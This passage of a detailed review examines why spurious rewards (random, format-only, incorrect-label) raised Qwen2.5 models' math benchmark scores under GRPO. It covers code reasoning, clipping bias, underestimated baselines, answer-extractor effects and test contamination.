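|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect label | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | 13.8 | 47% |

Shao and colleagues smoothed the scores over ten steps and reported the value at the end of each run, so a lucky choice of checkpoint can't explain the gains.

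The random reward is the hardest to explain, since under the drift formula a coin toss should change nothing on average. The model also gained 15 to 20 points when γ, the probability of reward, was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one of the 1,024 rollouts in a step earns a reward. With γ = 0, every advantage is zero, and the score did not change.

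Shao and colleagues suspected that the clipping rule explains why coin-toss rewards raise Qwen's scores. In their slides, they rejected the explanation that the coin toss mostly rewards good answers because the model mostly writes good answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a coin toss penalizes the common kind of answer as often as it reinforces it.

The order of the weaker rewards is less certain than the overall effect. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the study, reported a gain of 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for the random reward. In the June paper, the random reward was ahead. The difference may partly depend on when training stops. At step 150, the model scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the random reward. By step 300,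 the format-trained model had fallen to 63.2%, losing more than a third of its gain, while the random-reward model had risen to 70.8%.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made the more basic objection that several of these studies, including this one, had understated the models' scores before training.

### Other models and newer problems

Shao and colleagues ran the same experiment on eight more models. Qwen2.5-7B improved on MATH-500 with all five rewards and with one-example training. The gains ranged from 13.2 points, with one-example training, to 34.4 points.

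OLMo 2 7B gained 15.5 points from the ground-truth reward, so it could learn in this setup. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7.4 and 7.2 points from two of the more informative signals. The other nine runs on these two models changed the score by between −11.5 and +0.4 points. These included the runs with random and incorrect-label rewards, which had worked so well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little or no effect on OLMo and Llama, or made them worse.

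Within the Qwen family, the effect of the random reward depended on model size. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it took more than 100 steps to help and added only 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues conjectured that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that a spurious reward can elicit.

The instruction-trained models Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, including the ground truth. The team attributed this to the earlier training having already produced most of the available gain. That fits the idea that these rewards bring out a limited amount of ability that a model has but doesn't use, although a better algorithm or better data might have raised the scores further.

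The gains also shrank on new problems. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models before anyone had written the 2025 AIME, so its questions can't have been in their pretraining data. The next table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on the two years' exams.

| Reward | AIME 2024 (points) | AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 15.3 | Clearly the largest gain |
| Format | 10.3 | Between −0.4 and 4.5 |
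| Incorrect label | 10.2 | Between −0.4 and 4.5 |
| Random | 10.2 | Between −0.4 and 4.5 |

The scores are averages over eight attempts, but Shao and colleagues warned that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing on such a short exam. They suggested that the 2025 questions are less like what Qwen learned in pretraining, so eliciting existing knowledge no longer helps. Alternatively, Qwen may have memorized some of the older problems. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and the 2025 exam was harder for all the models, whatever the reward.

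### Reasoning in code

To find out what the spurious rewards were changing, Shao and colleagues compared answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 2 7B before training. The Qwen model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It then wrote the output it predicted and continued its answer from there. The researchers called this code reasoning and found nothing comparable in OLMo 2 7B.

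One question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program that applies the distance formula, predicted its output as 10.816653826391969, and then simplified √117 to the exact answer, 3√13. The predicted output is correct to 14 decimal places. But when asked for 999 in base six, the model wrote a suitable program and predicted the output 4323 instead of 4343.

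When Shao and colleagues replaced 999 with 1000 in the question, the model wrote much the same code and got the right answer. But it used prose and no code when they reworded the question as one about counting 999 objects with only the digits 0 to 5, though it treated this as the same problem and solved it. It also wrote no code for two other reworded questions. The researchers inferred that the model uses code when a question resembles pretraining text that came with code solutions. Interconnects guessed that this text included benchmark questions with the numbers changed, but Alibaba has not published the data that could confirm it.

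These examples bear on whether RLVR changes responses to particular prompts or behavior in general. Code reasoning is a general habit that appears across hundreds of different problems, but whether it appears on a given problem depends on how the prompt is worded.

Code reasoning went with higher accuracy in some models and lower accuracy in others:

| Model, before RLVR | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
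|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

OLMo 2 7B SFT is OLMo 2 7B after its developers trained it further on example instructions and answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the original OLMo 2 7B and the instruction-trained Llama models wrote no code. The 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is probably a mistake. The paper's introduction gives 28.0%, and only that figure is consistent with an overall score of 49.4%.

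Some groups are very small. OLMo 2 7B SFT answered only about 10 of the 500 problems without code, so its 40.0% represents about four right answers. The problems a model answers in code may also be easier or harder than the rest. The table therefore shows only a correlation, and the evidence for it is weak in the last row.

### How much of the gain came from code

During training, Shao and colleagues counted the answers that contained the word "python". On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share rose from 65% to about 90% within 15 steps under every reward except the random one. Under the random reward, it climbed more slowly but reached 95.6%.

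They then sorted the test problems by how the model answered them before and after training: in code both times, in prose both times, or with a switch in either direction. For each group d of problems, they calculated the share of the total gain that came from it:

$$C_d=\frac{\text{right answers in } d \text{ after training}-\text{right answers in } d \text{ before}}{\text{right answers overall after training}-\text{right answers overall before}}.$$

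Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from problems where it switched from prose to code. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share was 78.7%. Qwen2.5-7B instead switched from code to prose, in which it was more accurate, and these switches accounted for 93.9% of its gain. That average covers only the rewards that changed the model's style.

The 58.3% conceals large differences between the rewards. The counts that the team published for step 150 give these figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

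| Reward | MATH-500 | Answers with code | Share of gain: prose to code | Share of gain: prose both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 47% | 25% | 43% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 50% | 21% |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 86% | 59% | 15% |
| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 75% | 7% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 82% | 21% |

The switch to code accounts for most of the gain under the three spurious rewards but only a quarter of it under the ground-truth reward. With the random reward, the model switched from prose to code on 142 problems, and its accuracy on those rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. On problems it answered in code both before and after training, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, so the model had not become better at reasoning in code.

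But the switch to code can't fully explain the gains, because answers that stayed in prose also improved under every reward. In the random-reward run, the number of correct answers to the 33 problems that stayed in prose rose from 15 to 31. The base model's prose answers must often have failed for reasons other than a lack of mathematical ability. Repetition may be one reason, since Wang and colleagues had found that about 20% of this model's answers ended in an endless loop. Shao and colleagues noticed that answers with code often avoided this problem, so code may have helped partly by letting the model finish its answers.

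Under the ground-truth reward, code use rose sharply at first, as it did under the other rewards, then fell below its starting level. Shao and colleagues linked the fall to the model's growing accuracy in prose and took this as a sign that the model learns something real from correct rewards. The accuracy figures are consistent with this: at step 150, the model's prose answers were right 82% of the time and its code answers 74%, whereas code had been more accurate before training. When a group of rollouts contains both styles, the ground-truth reward gives a higher average advantage to the style that is right more often, which pushes the model toward prose. A format reward treats both styles the same as long as the answer is in a box.

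That comparison uses different problems for each style, and the ones still answered in prose may be easier. Prose was also more accurate after random-reward training, by 80% to 62%, but a random reward can't favor the more accurate style. Any reward that tracks right answers should therefore reduce code use, so a drop in code use doesn't by itself prove that the model learned new mathematics.

### Encouraging and forbidding code

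If code reasoning causes part of the gain, inducing it by other means should also raise the score. Shao and colleagues first tried this without training, by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change (points) | MATH-500, usual opening | MATH-500, Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2% | 60.4% |
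| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | −2.8 | 21.4% | 18.6% |

One sentence prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write code raised its score by about 70% as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. With the same sentence, the Llama models got fewer than half as many answers right. These results mostly fit the earlier table, because prompting for code hurt models that had used it badly or not at all. Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception, since it had never written code unprompted but still gained 10 points.

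One weakness of this test is that almost any change of prompt can move Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text added 19.4 points without any training. A gain of 15.0 points from a sentence about Python is therefore not strong evidence that code in particular was responsible.

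Next, the team trained the models with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the word "python" and 0 for any other. After 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses used code. The scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models rose at least as much as they had with the Python sentence, while the other models improved little or not at all. Like the random reward, this reward does not depend on the answer, but it consistently favors one style.

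Shao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, combining their original rewards with a ban on code. A response earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". They trained for about 60 steps. If the gains depended on code, the ban should have eliminated them.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only the format reward stopped improving the model under the ban on code. The incorrect-label reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as it had without the ban, although its gains on AMC and AIME were smaller. The ground-truth reward still worked. Code reasoning was therefore necessary for the format reward's effect but not for the incorrect-label reward's effect on MATH-500. The published runs with a ban do not include the random reward, for which the switch to code had accounted for the largest share of the gain. Such a run would be hard to interpret, because adding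 a ban on code would make the random reward informative.

The ban on code often helped the models that used code badly. OLMo 2 7B SFT got worse with the format and incorrect-label rewards alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the ban was added. A reward that doesn't check for correct answers can therefore improve a model outside the Qwen family if it discourages behavior that was lowering the model's scores.

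Shao and colleagues presented code reasoning as a case study, not a complete explanation. They found that repetition was another such habit. A reward of 0 for any response that repeated a string more than 10 times, and 1 for all others, raised both Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on MATH-500 and AMC. It did little for the other models, whose responses were less repetitive to begin with. The Qwen2.5-Math models seem to have had several faults or unused strengths that a simple reward could change across many prompts at once.

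### Why wrong labels can help

Shao and colleagues proposed two reasons why a reward for wrong answers might improve a model. The first is that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. In the wind problem from the one-example study, for instance, a solution that ends in 12.8 instead of 12.7 can be correct in every step but the last. In their slides, they added that a few of the "wrong" labels were variants of the correct answer that the answer-extraction software had failed to recognize.

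The second proposed reason is that the incorrect-label reward works partly as a format reward. A response can match a label only if the checker can extract an answer from it. A response that loops until it reaches the length limit gets no reward, so training favors finished responses with extractable answers, even when those answers are wrong.

The team did not test either idea directly, but the runs with code banned provide some evidence. In those runs, the format reward stopped working, while the incorrect-label reward kept its full MATH-500 gain. If the incorrect-label reward worked only through format, the ban should have stopped it from working too.

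Training on incorrect labels made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use more code and Qwen2.5-7B use less. Each model shifted toward the style in which it was more accurate. Rewarding only wrong answers can have this effect if careful reasoning leads to the model's most common wrong answer more often than careless reasoning does. On OLMo 2 7B SFT, however, only the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards reduced the use of code.

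The result is less strange than it first sounds because each incorrect label is the answer that the model itself gives most often. On these problems, the incorrect-label reward is the same as the majority-vote reward, and the two runs differ only in which problems they include. Both reinforce the model's most common answer to each problem over its rarer ones. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can learn from arbitrary wrong answers, such as a label of 7 for every problem.

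### How the explanation changed between versions

In the abstract of the June 2025 version, Shao and colleagues listed the gains from all the rewards. They hypothesized that RLVR must somehow be bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining, but wrote that "the exact mechanism remains a topic for future work".

Shao and colleagues posted a revision on February 25, 2026, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that year. In the new abstract, they mention only the gains from random and ground-truth rewards. They attribute the random-reward gains to GRPO's clipping rule, which introduces a bias that can amplify behaviors the model already gives high probability, even when the reward carries no information. Code reasoning is now one example of such a behavior. They end by warning that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen "that do not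 reflect genuine capability improvements".

In the June 2025 paper, the team had already derived the clipping bias and run experiments with clipping switched off, but they presented the mechanism as a conjecture and left open whether other factors contributed. In the 2026 revision, they state it as a finding. By then, Chen and colleagues had also linked clipping under spurious rewards to lower policy entropy, but found that lower entropy alone did not improve a model.

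Clipping is directly relevant only to the random reward. The format, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards depend on the response, so they can favor some answers over others without clipping. The revised explanation therefore covers the random-reward result, the most surprising of the five, and is separate from the two hypotheses about incorrect labels.

The revision is also more cautious about what the gains mean. Its abstract still opens with the claim that spurious rewards can elicit strong mathematical reasoning in some models, but now adds that such gains need not reflect greater capability. The two statements are compatible if "elicit" means that the model more often uses a method it already had. A user who gives the model one attempt at each problem would still see more right answers, at least on problems like those in MATH-500.

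The team limited its conclusions to training at a scale academic groups can afford. In Interconnects, Lambert argued that leading companies were already using far more computation for reinforcement learning, and he expected training at that scale to teach models new behaviors. An experiment with 300 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model can't show whether it does.

In a plain-language summary for ICML, Shao and colleagues advised researchers working at smaller scale to test several model families and include spurious rewards as a control. Choshen and colleagues had similarly used a constant reward as a control in machine translation.

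## 2025 to 2026: whether the gains were measured correctly

An evaluation that scores the untrained model too low exaggerates the gain from training. In May 2025, the month of the first report on spurious rewards, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that most of the popular RLVR papers they examined had this problem. They also argued that better prompts and settings could produce much of the reported improvement without any training.

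### Higher starting scores

The essay covers seven papers, including the one-example study and *Spurious Rewards*. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the essay on the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the others as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and a paper on a method called VeriFree. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the untrained model with either Alibaba's official figure or the results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models in one standard setup. They did not rerun any models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model than these sources did. In several cases,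 the trained model scored below the properly tested untrained one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that small choices in an evaluation can change scores more than many training methods do. Changing the sampling temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers changed AIME scores by up to 8 points. When they tuned the settings for each model and averaged three runs on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% before any reinforcement learning, compared with 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards* and 51.0% in the one-example study. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 51.7%, compared with 36.0% in the one-example study, although its runs had a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

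The next table recalculates the MATH-500 gains from these higher starting scores.

| Model and training | Score after training | Original gain (points) | Gain over the higher baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ground-truth reward | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, incorrect-label reward | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| 7B, random reward | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, format reward | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
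| 7B, wind problem only | 79.2% | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| 1.5B, wind problem only | 72.8% | 36.8 | 21.1 |

About half of the gain remains for the ground-truth reward and slightly more for one-example training. Less than a third remains for the random reward, and none for the format reward.

This subtraction combines scores from different setups. If the better setup also raised the trained models' scores, the last column would understate the gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues checked this for LIMR, the study that cut the training set sixfold, by testing both its starting model and its trained model in the better setup. In LIMR's own evaluation, the score rose from 52.4% before training to 78.0% after. In the better setup, it rose from 64.3% to 76.5%. The trained model scored slightly lower there, and the gain fell by half, to 12.2 points. Two other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary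 RLVR scored 12.6 and 15.1 points above it, close to the 14.2 points in the table. These results support the table's figure for the ground-truth reward, but they are not a direct test of the models trained with spurious rewards.

Some of Alibaba's official scores come from prompts that contain worked examples, which help a model follow the required format. Chandak and colleagues conceded that it is not fully fair to compare these scores with those of trained models that saw no examples. But they argued that training said to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

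The gain from random rewards may also vary from run to run. In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with random rewards. With GRPO, the model improved in one run and got worse in another with a different random seed. With RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms without GRPO's clipping rule, scores stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, had seen large gains at every nonzero reward probability they tried. The two teams used different training problems, and neither did enough runs to show how often random rewards help.

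### Why the untrained models scored so low

One cause is the endless repetition that Wang and colleagues found in about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers to MATH-500. Only about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers repeated in this way, which may be one reason Llama gained so little from the same training. Only 59.6% of the 1.5B model's answers contained the box that the prompt asks for, and most of the rest were probably the ones that got stuck repeating.

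Wang and colleagues' usual rule-based grader could also miss a right answer if the model didn't put it in a box. To check, they had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, judge whether each response contained the right answer, boxed or not. They compared its judgments with the rule-based grader's during training on the wind problem.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
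| Answers with a box | 59.6% | 83.6% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy, rule-based grader | 36.0% | 53.8% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy, QwQ-32B | 35.8% | 57.2% | 70.6% | 71.8% | 73.6% | 74.6% |

The two graders gave almost the same accuracy before training, so when the untrained model left out the box, it had usually not given the right answer anywhere in its response. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose by 38 percentage points in the first 60 steps, when most of the accuracy gain also occurred. That share then fell slightly while accuracy kept rising, so the later improvement must have a different cause.

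Prompt templates lowered scores too. A chat template surrounds a question with markers that show who is speaking, often with standing instructions. Developers train instruction models on this layout, but base models are not adapted to it. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Alibaba's official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning then mostly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it had reached before this training when it used no template and always chose the most probable next token. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-trained models, by contrast, did worse without their template. It is therefore hard to find one prompt that measures a model fairly both before and after training.

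Spurious Rewards found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, from 49.4% to 68.8%. The prompt placed the question inside lorem ipsum, the imitation Latin that designers use as filler, and it beat every standard prompt the paper tested. The resulting score was only two points below the score after 300 steps of training with random rewards. The filler contains no advice about mathematics or how to present an answer. It may help by preventing some unhelpful behavior that the default prompt triggers, but the paper did not establish the reason.

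The team reported this prompt because it gave high gains, and other filler might give smaller ones. The team also found that its training results held across several prompts, which would be surprising if training had only fixed the model's response to one badly chosen prompt.

### A format reward and a worked example

Wang and colleagues tested whether one-example training only corrects the format of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the wind problem again, but gave a reward of 1 to any response from which the grader could extract a final answer, right or wrong.

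| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.4% | 72.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 43.8% | 51.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 31.6% | 33.5% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 22.1% | 29.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.8% | 15.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Average | 17.6% | 29.2% | 35.0% |

The format reward produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain, but only a quarter of the gain on AIME 2024. Both rewards led to a similar share of boxed answers, so boxing doesn't explain the 7.4-point difference between them on MATH-500.

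Training on the full pool of 1,209 problems shows almost the same split between the format reward and the correct-answer reward as one-example training. On the full pool, the format reward brought the model to 65.0% on MATH-500 and the correct-answer reward brought it to 73.6%. Training on a single problem beats the format reward only for some problems. Training on just the cube-root step of the wind problem did no better than the format reward on MATH-500 and less than a point better on average over the six benchmarks.

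A format reward can change more than the format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, switched to code when trained with one. The 80% on MATH-500 is therefore the share of the gain that training could produce without information about which answers were right, and better formatting may account for only part of it.

Wang and colleagues also tested the wind problem without training on it, by putting it in the prompt with a model-written solution as an example. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RLVR on the same problem. The untrained model with the example beat the trained model without it on three of the six benchmarks, but its average was lower, at 37.4% compared with 40.2%. The example helped the 1.5B model less, bringing its MATH-500 score to 59.0%, compared with 72.8% after training.

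The four standard examples from Alibaba's evaluation software worked less well. With them, the 7B model scored 59.2% on MATH-500, and its average over the six benchmarks fell slightly. It is not clear why the wind problem worked so much better.

Instruction training leaves much less for reinforcement learning to correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which already scored 73.4% on MATH-500, gained only 1.2 points from training on the wind problem. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the 7B math model scored 82.9%, more than any of the three models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning.

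### Separating the answer from the box

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, an October 2026 paper, measured how much of a gain depends on where the grading software looks for the answer. The method needs no new training. It grades the same responses twice: once with an extractor h copied from public evaluation code, and once with a fixed extractor ω that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. Each extractor gives a gain,

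$$g_h=\mathrm{acc}_h(\text{trained})-\mathrm{acc}_h(\text{base}),\qquad g_\omega=\mathrm{acc}_\omega(\text{trained})-\mathrm{acc}_\omega(\text{base}),$$

where acc is the accuracy that the extractor reports. The format share is the part of the reported gain that the fixed extractor does not find:

$$\text{format share}=\frac{g_h-g_\omega}{g_h}.$$

On one science question, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its final answer, B, in a sentence, while the model trained from it put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed one, so 68% of the original gain was due to format.

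Lyu applied the method to four models that the SimpleRL project had trained with ordinary RLVR on mathematics, three based on Qwen models and one on Mistral-7B. On ARC-Challenge and two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%. The estimate was 77% when other language models, instead of the fixed extractor, read a sample of 2,720 responses.

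On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the format gain was close to zero with the extractors that read only boxes, because the base models already put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in a box. Similarly, in the one-example study, grading with QwQ-32B found almost no additional correct answers outside the box before training. The 82% figure therefore does not apply to the MATH-500 gains in this dispute. The method also counts an answer as wrong if the model never states it, so learning to finish an answer instead of endlessly repeating a phrase counts as a real improvement, not a format gain.

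The estimate also depends on the models, prompts and extractors Lyu chose. It was 56% with Alibaba's own extractor, which also reads letters in the text. For one model on one test, it was 31% in a pilot with a different prompt, compared with 86% to 88% under the two main prompts. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by another method, the format share was 2%, with an interval of −19% to 20%, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu tested no models trained on a single problem or with spurious rewards.

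### How much is left to explain

One-example training raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 28 points, but only about half of that gain remains over the better baseline, and only 4 points remain over a prompt with the worked example. On the 1.5B model, 7 to 21 points of the 37-point gain remain, depending on whether it is compared with the format reward, the worked example or the better baseline. The random reward has the smallest remaining gain, with its 21 points on the 7B model shrinking to 6.5 over the better baseline and 2 over the placeholder prompt.

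The smallest of these remainders may be too low, because a prompt that helps the untrained model might also help the trained one, and the subtraction doesn't account for this. Even so, format and prompt repair probably account for at least half of the MATH-500 gain from training on one problem and more than two thirds of the gain from training with random rewards.

Such repairs change the model's general behavior. Finishing an answer and putting it in a box is much the same task on every problem, so a model can learn it on one problem and then do it on 500 others. This makes the early gains from one-example training much less surprising. It does not explain why rewarding correct answers on the wind problem led to a better AIME 2024 score than rewarding format, although the difference was only two questions out of 30. It also does not explain why accuracy kept rising after almost every answer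 had a box.

The better baselines also don't explain why a random reward should repair anything, since it favors no answer over another, unlike a format reward, which directly favors finished answers. Nor can any of these checks show whether a model that finally gives the right answer worked it out or remembered it from pretraining.

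## July 2025 to January 2026: memorized test problems

In July 2025, a team based mostly at Fudan University argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 models gain from random and wrong rewards mainly because of contamination, meaning that the test problems were in their pretraining text. MATH-500 and older contest problems appear on public websites, often with solutions, and developers find it hard to remove every copy. If a model has stored the answers, training only has to make it recall them.

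The Fudan team compared this explanation with a simpler one, that Qwen is so strong in mathematics that even noisy training helps it. Spurious rewards should also help on problems Qwen can't have seen if strength is the cause, but not if memory is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, later listed contamination, model strength and GRPO's clipping rule as competing explanations and described the question as open.

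### Completing a problem from its first part

To look for memorized problems, the team gave a model only the first part of a problem's text, without a chat template, and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly. For example, when given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1-8B continued with a different question about divisors.

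The table shows how often each model completed a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

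The 2025 AIME and this version of LiveMathBench, a set of math problems, are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, so they serve as controls. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams make the cleanest comparison because they have the same format and are only a year apart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. A general ability to guess how math problems end would have helped on both exams. Models can sometimes guess the ending when little text is missing. After seeing 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 2025 problems and Llama completed 3.

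A second version of the test checks whether the model can answer a problem correctly when shown only part of it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly with 60% of the text, and 41.2% with 40% of the text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* contrasts the first figure with 2.4% for Llama 3.1-8B, but that model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same setting, so it could hardly have scored higher. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison because it solved 43.6% of the complete problems. It solved 15.0% of those cut to 60%, which suggests that a model can sometimes guess the missing part or reach the right number by accident, but Qwen's score is far higher.

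The continuations often contained orderly solutions, some with Python code that the model could not run. The team inferred that the pretraining text probably included the problems with worked solutions. This would also be consistent with the code reasoning that Shao and colleagues had found in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The newer Qwen3 base models showed the same pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base completed the text of 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each, but Qwen3-14B, which was trained further, completed only 7.4%. A low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that the problems were absent from a model's pretraining text.

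### Fresh arithmetic problems

The completion test shows that Qwen2.5 had memorized many test problems, but not that this caused the gains from spurious rewards. To test the cause, the Fudan team wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build a problem with n steps, it takes two shorter expressions whose steps add up to n − 1 and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The team generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

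$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2\approx 8586.000365.$$

A model rarely gets every decimal of such an answer right, so a reward of 1 for an exact match would almost never occur. The team used a graded reward instead. If a is the model's answer and b the right one, the reward is

$$r=1-0.5\,\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big)-0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

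where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the relative error. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1. An answer of 8600 earns about 0.5, because it is off by more than 1 but by less than 0.2%. An answer of 0 earns nothing. A rough estimate can therefore earn half the reward, and an average reward on this test is not a percentage of right answers.

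The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for testing. The results depended strongly on the reward:

- With the correct graded reward, the test score rose steadily. It passed the average that the untrained model reached when the team counted only the best of its 16 answers to each problem.
- With random rewards, training was unstable. The model gained little on five-step problems, and the gains largely disappeared on ten-step ones.
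- With the incorrect-label reward, the model also stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains. The team attributed these to learning the answer format.
- With an inverted reward, which favors wrong answers of any kind, performance quickly collapsed.

Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with correct rewards, though not beyond the best of its 16 original answers. With spurious rewards, its score fell.

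The team concluded that strength in mathematics does not explain the gains on MATH-500, because Qwen still outperformed Llama on the new problems but no longer benefited from spurious rewards. The evidence for this is weakened by other differences between the two tests. RandomCalculation tests long decimal calculations, while most MATH-500 problems require a model to choose a method. The team also changed the training problems, not just the test problems. A cleaner experiment would repeat the original training with random rewards and then test the model on new problems similar to those in MATH-500. The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who found that spurious rewards added at most 4.5 points on the 2025 AIME.

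The team also compared the model's answers before and after training using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on arithmetic problems of both lengths. *Reasoning or Memorization?* treats this as further evidence of memorization. But the overlap on MATH-500 was almost as high after training with correct rewards, at 0.56, so it mostly depends on the test rather than the reward. The model may also solve familiar kinds of problems in similar ways before and after training without having memorized them.

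### From a random reward to a remembered answer

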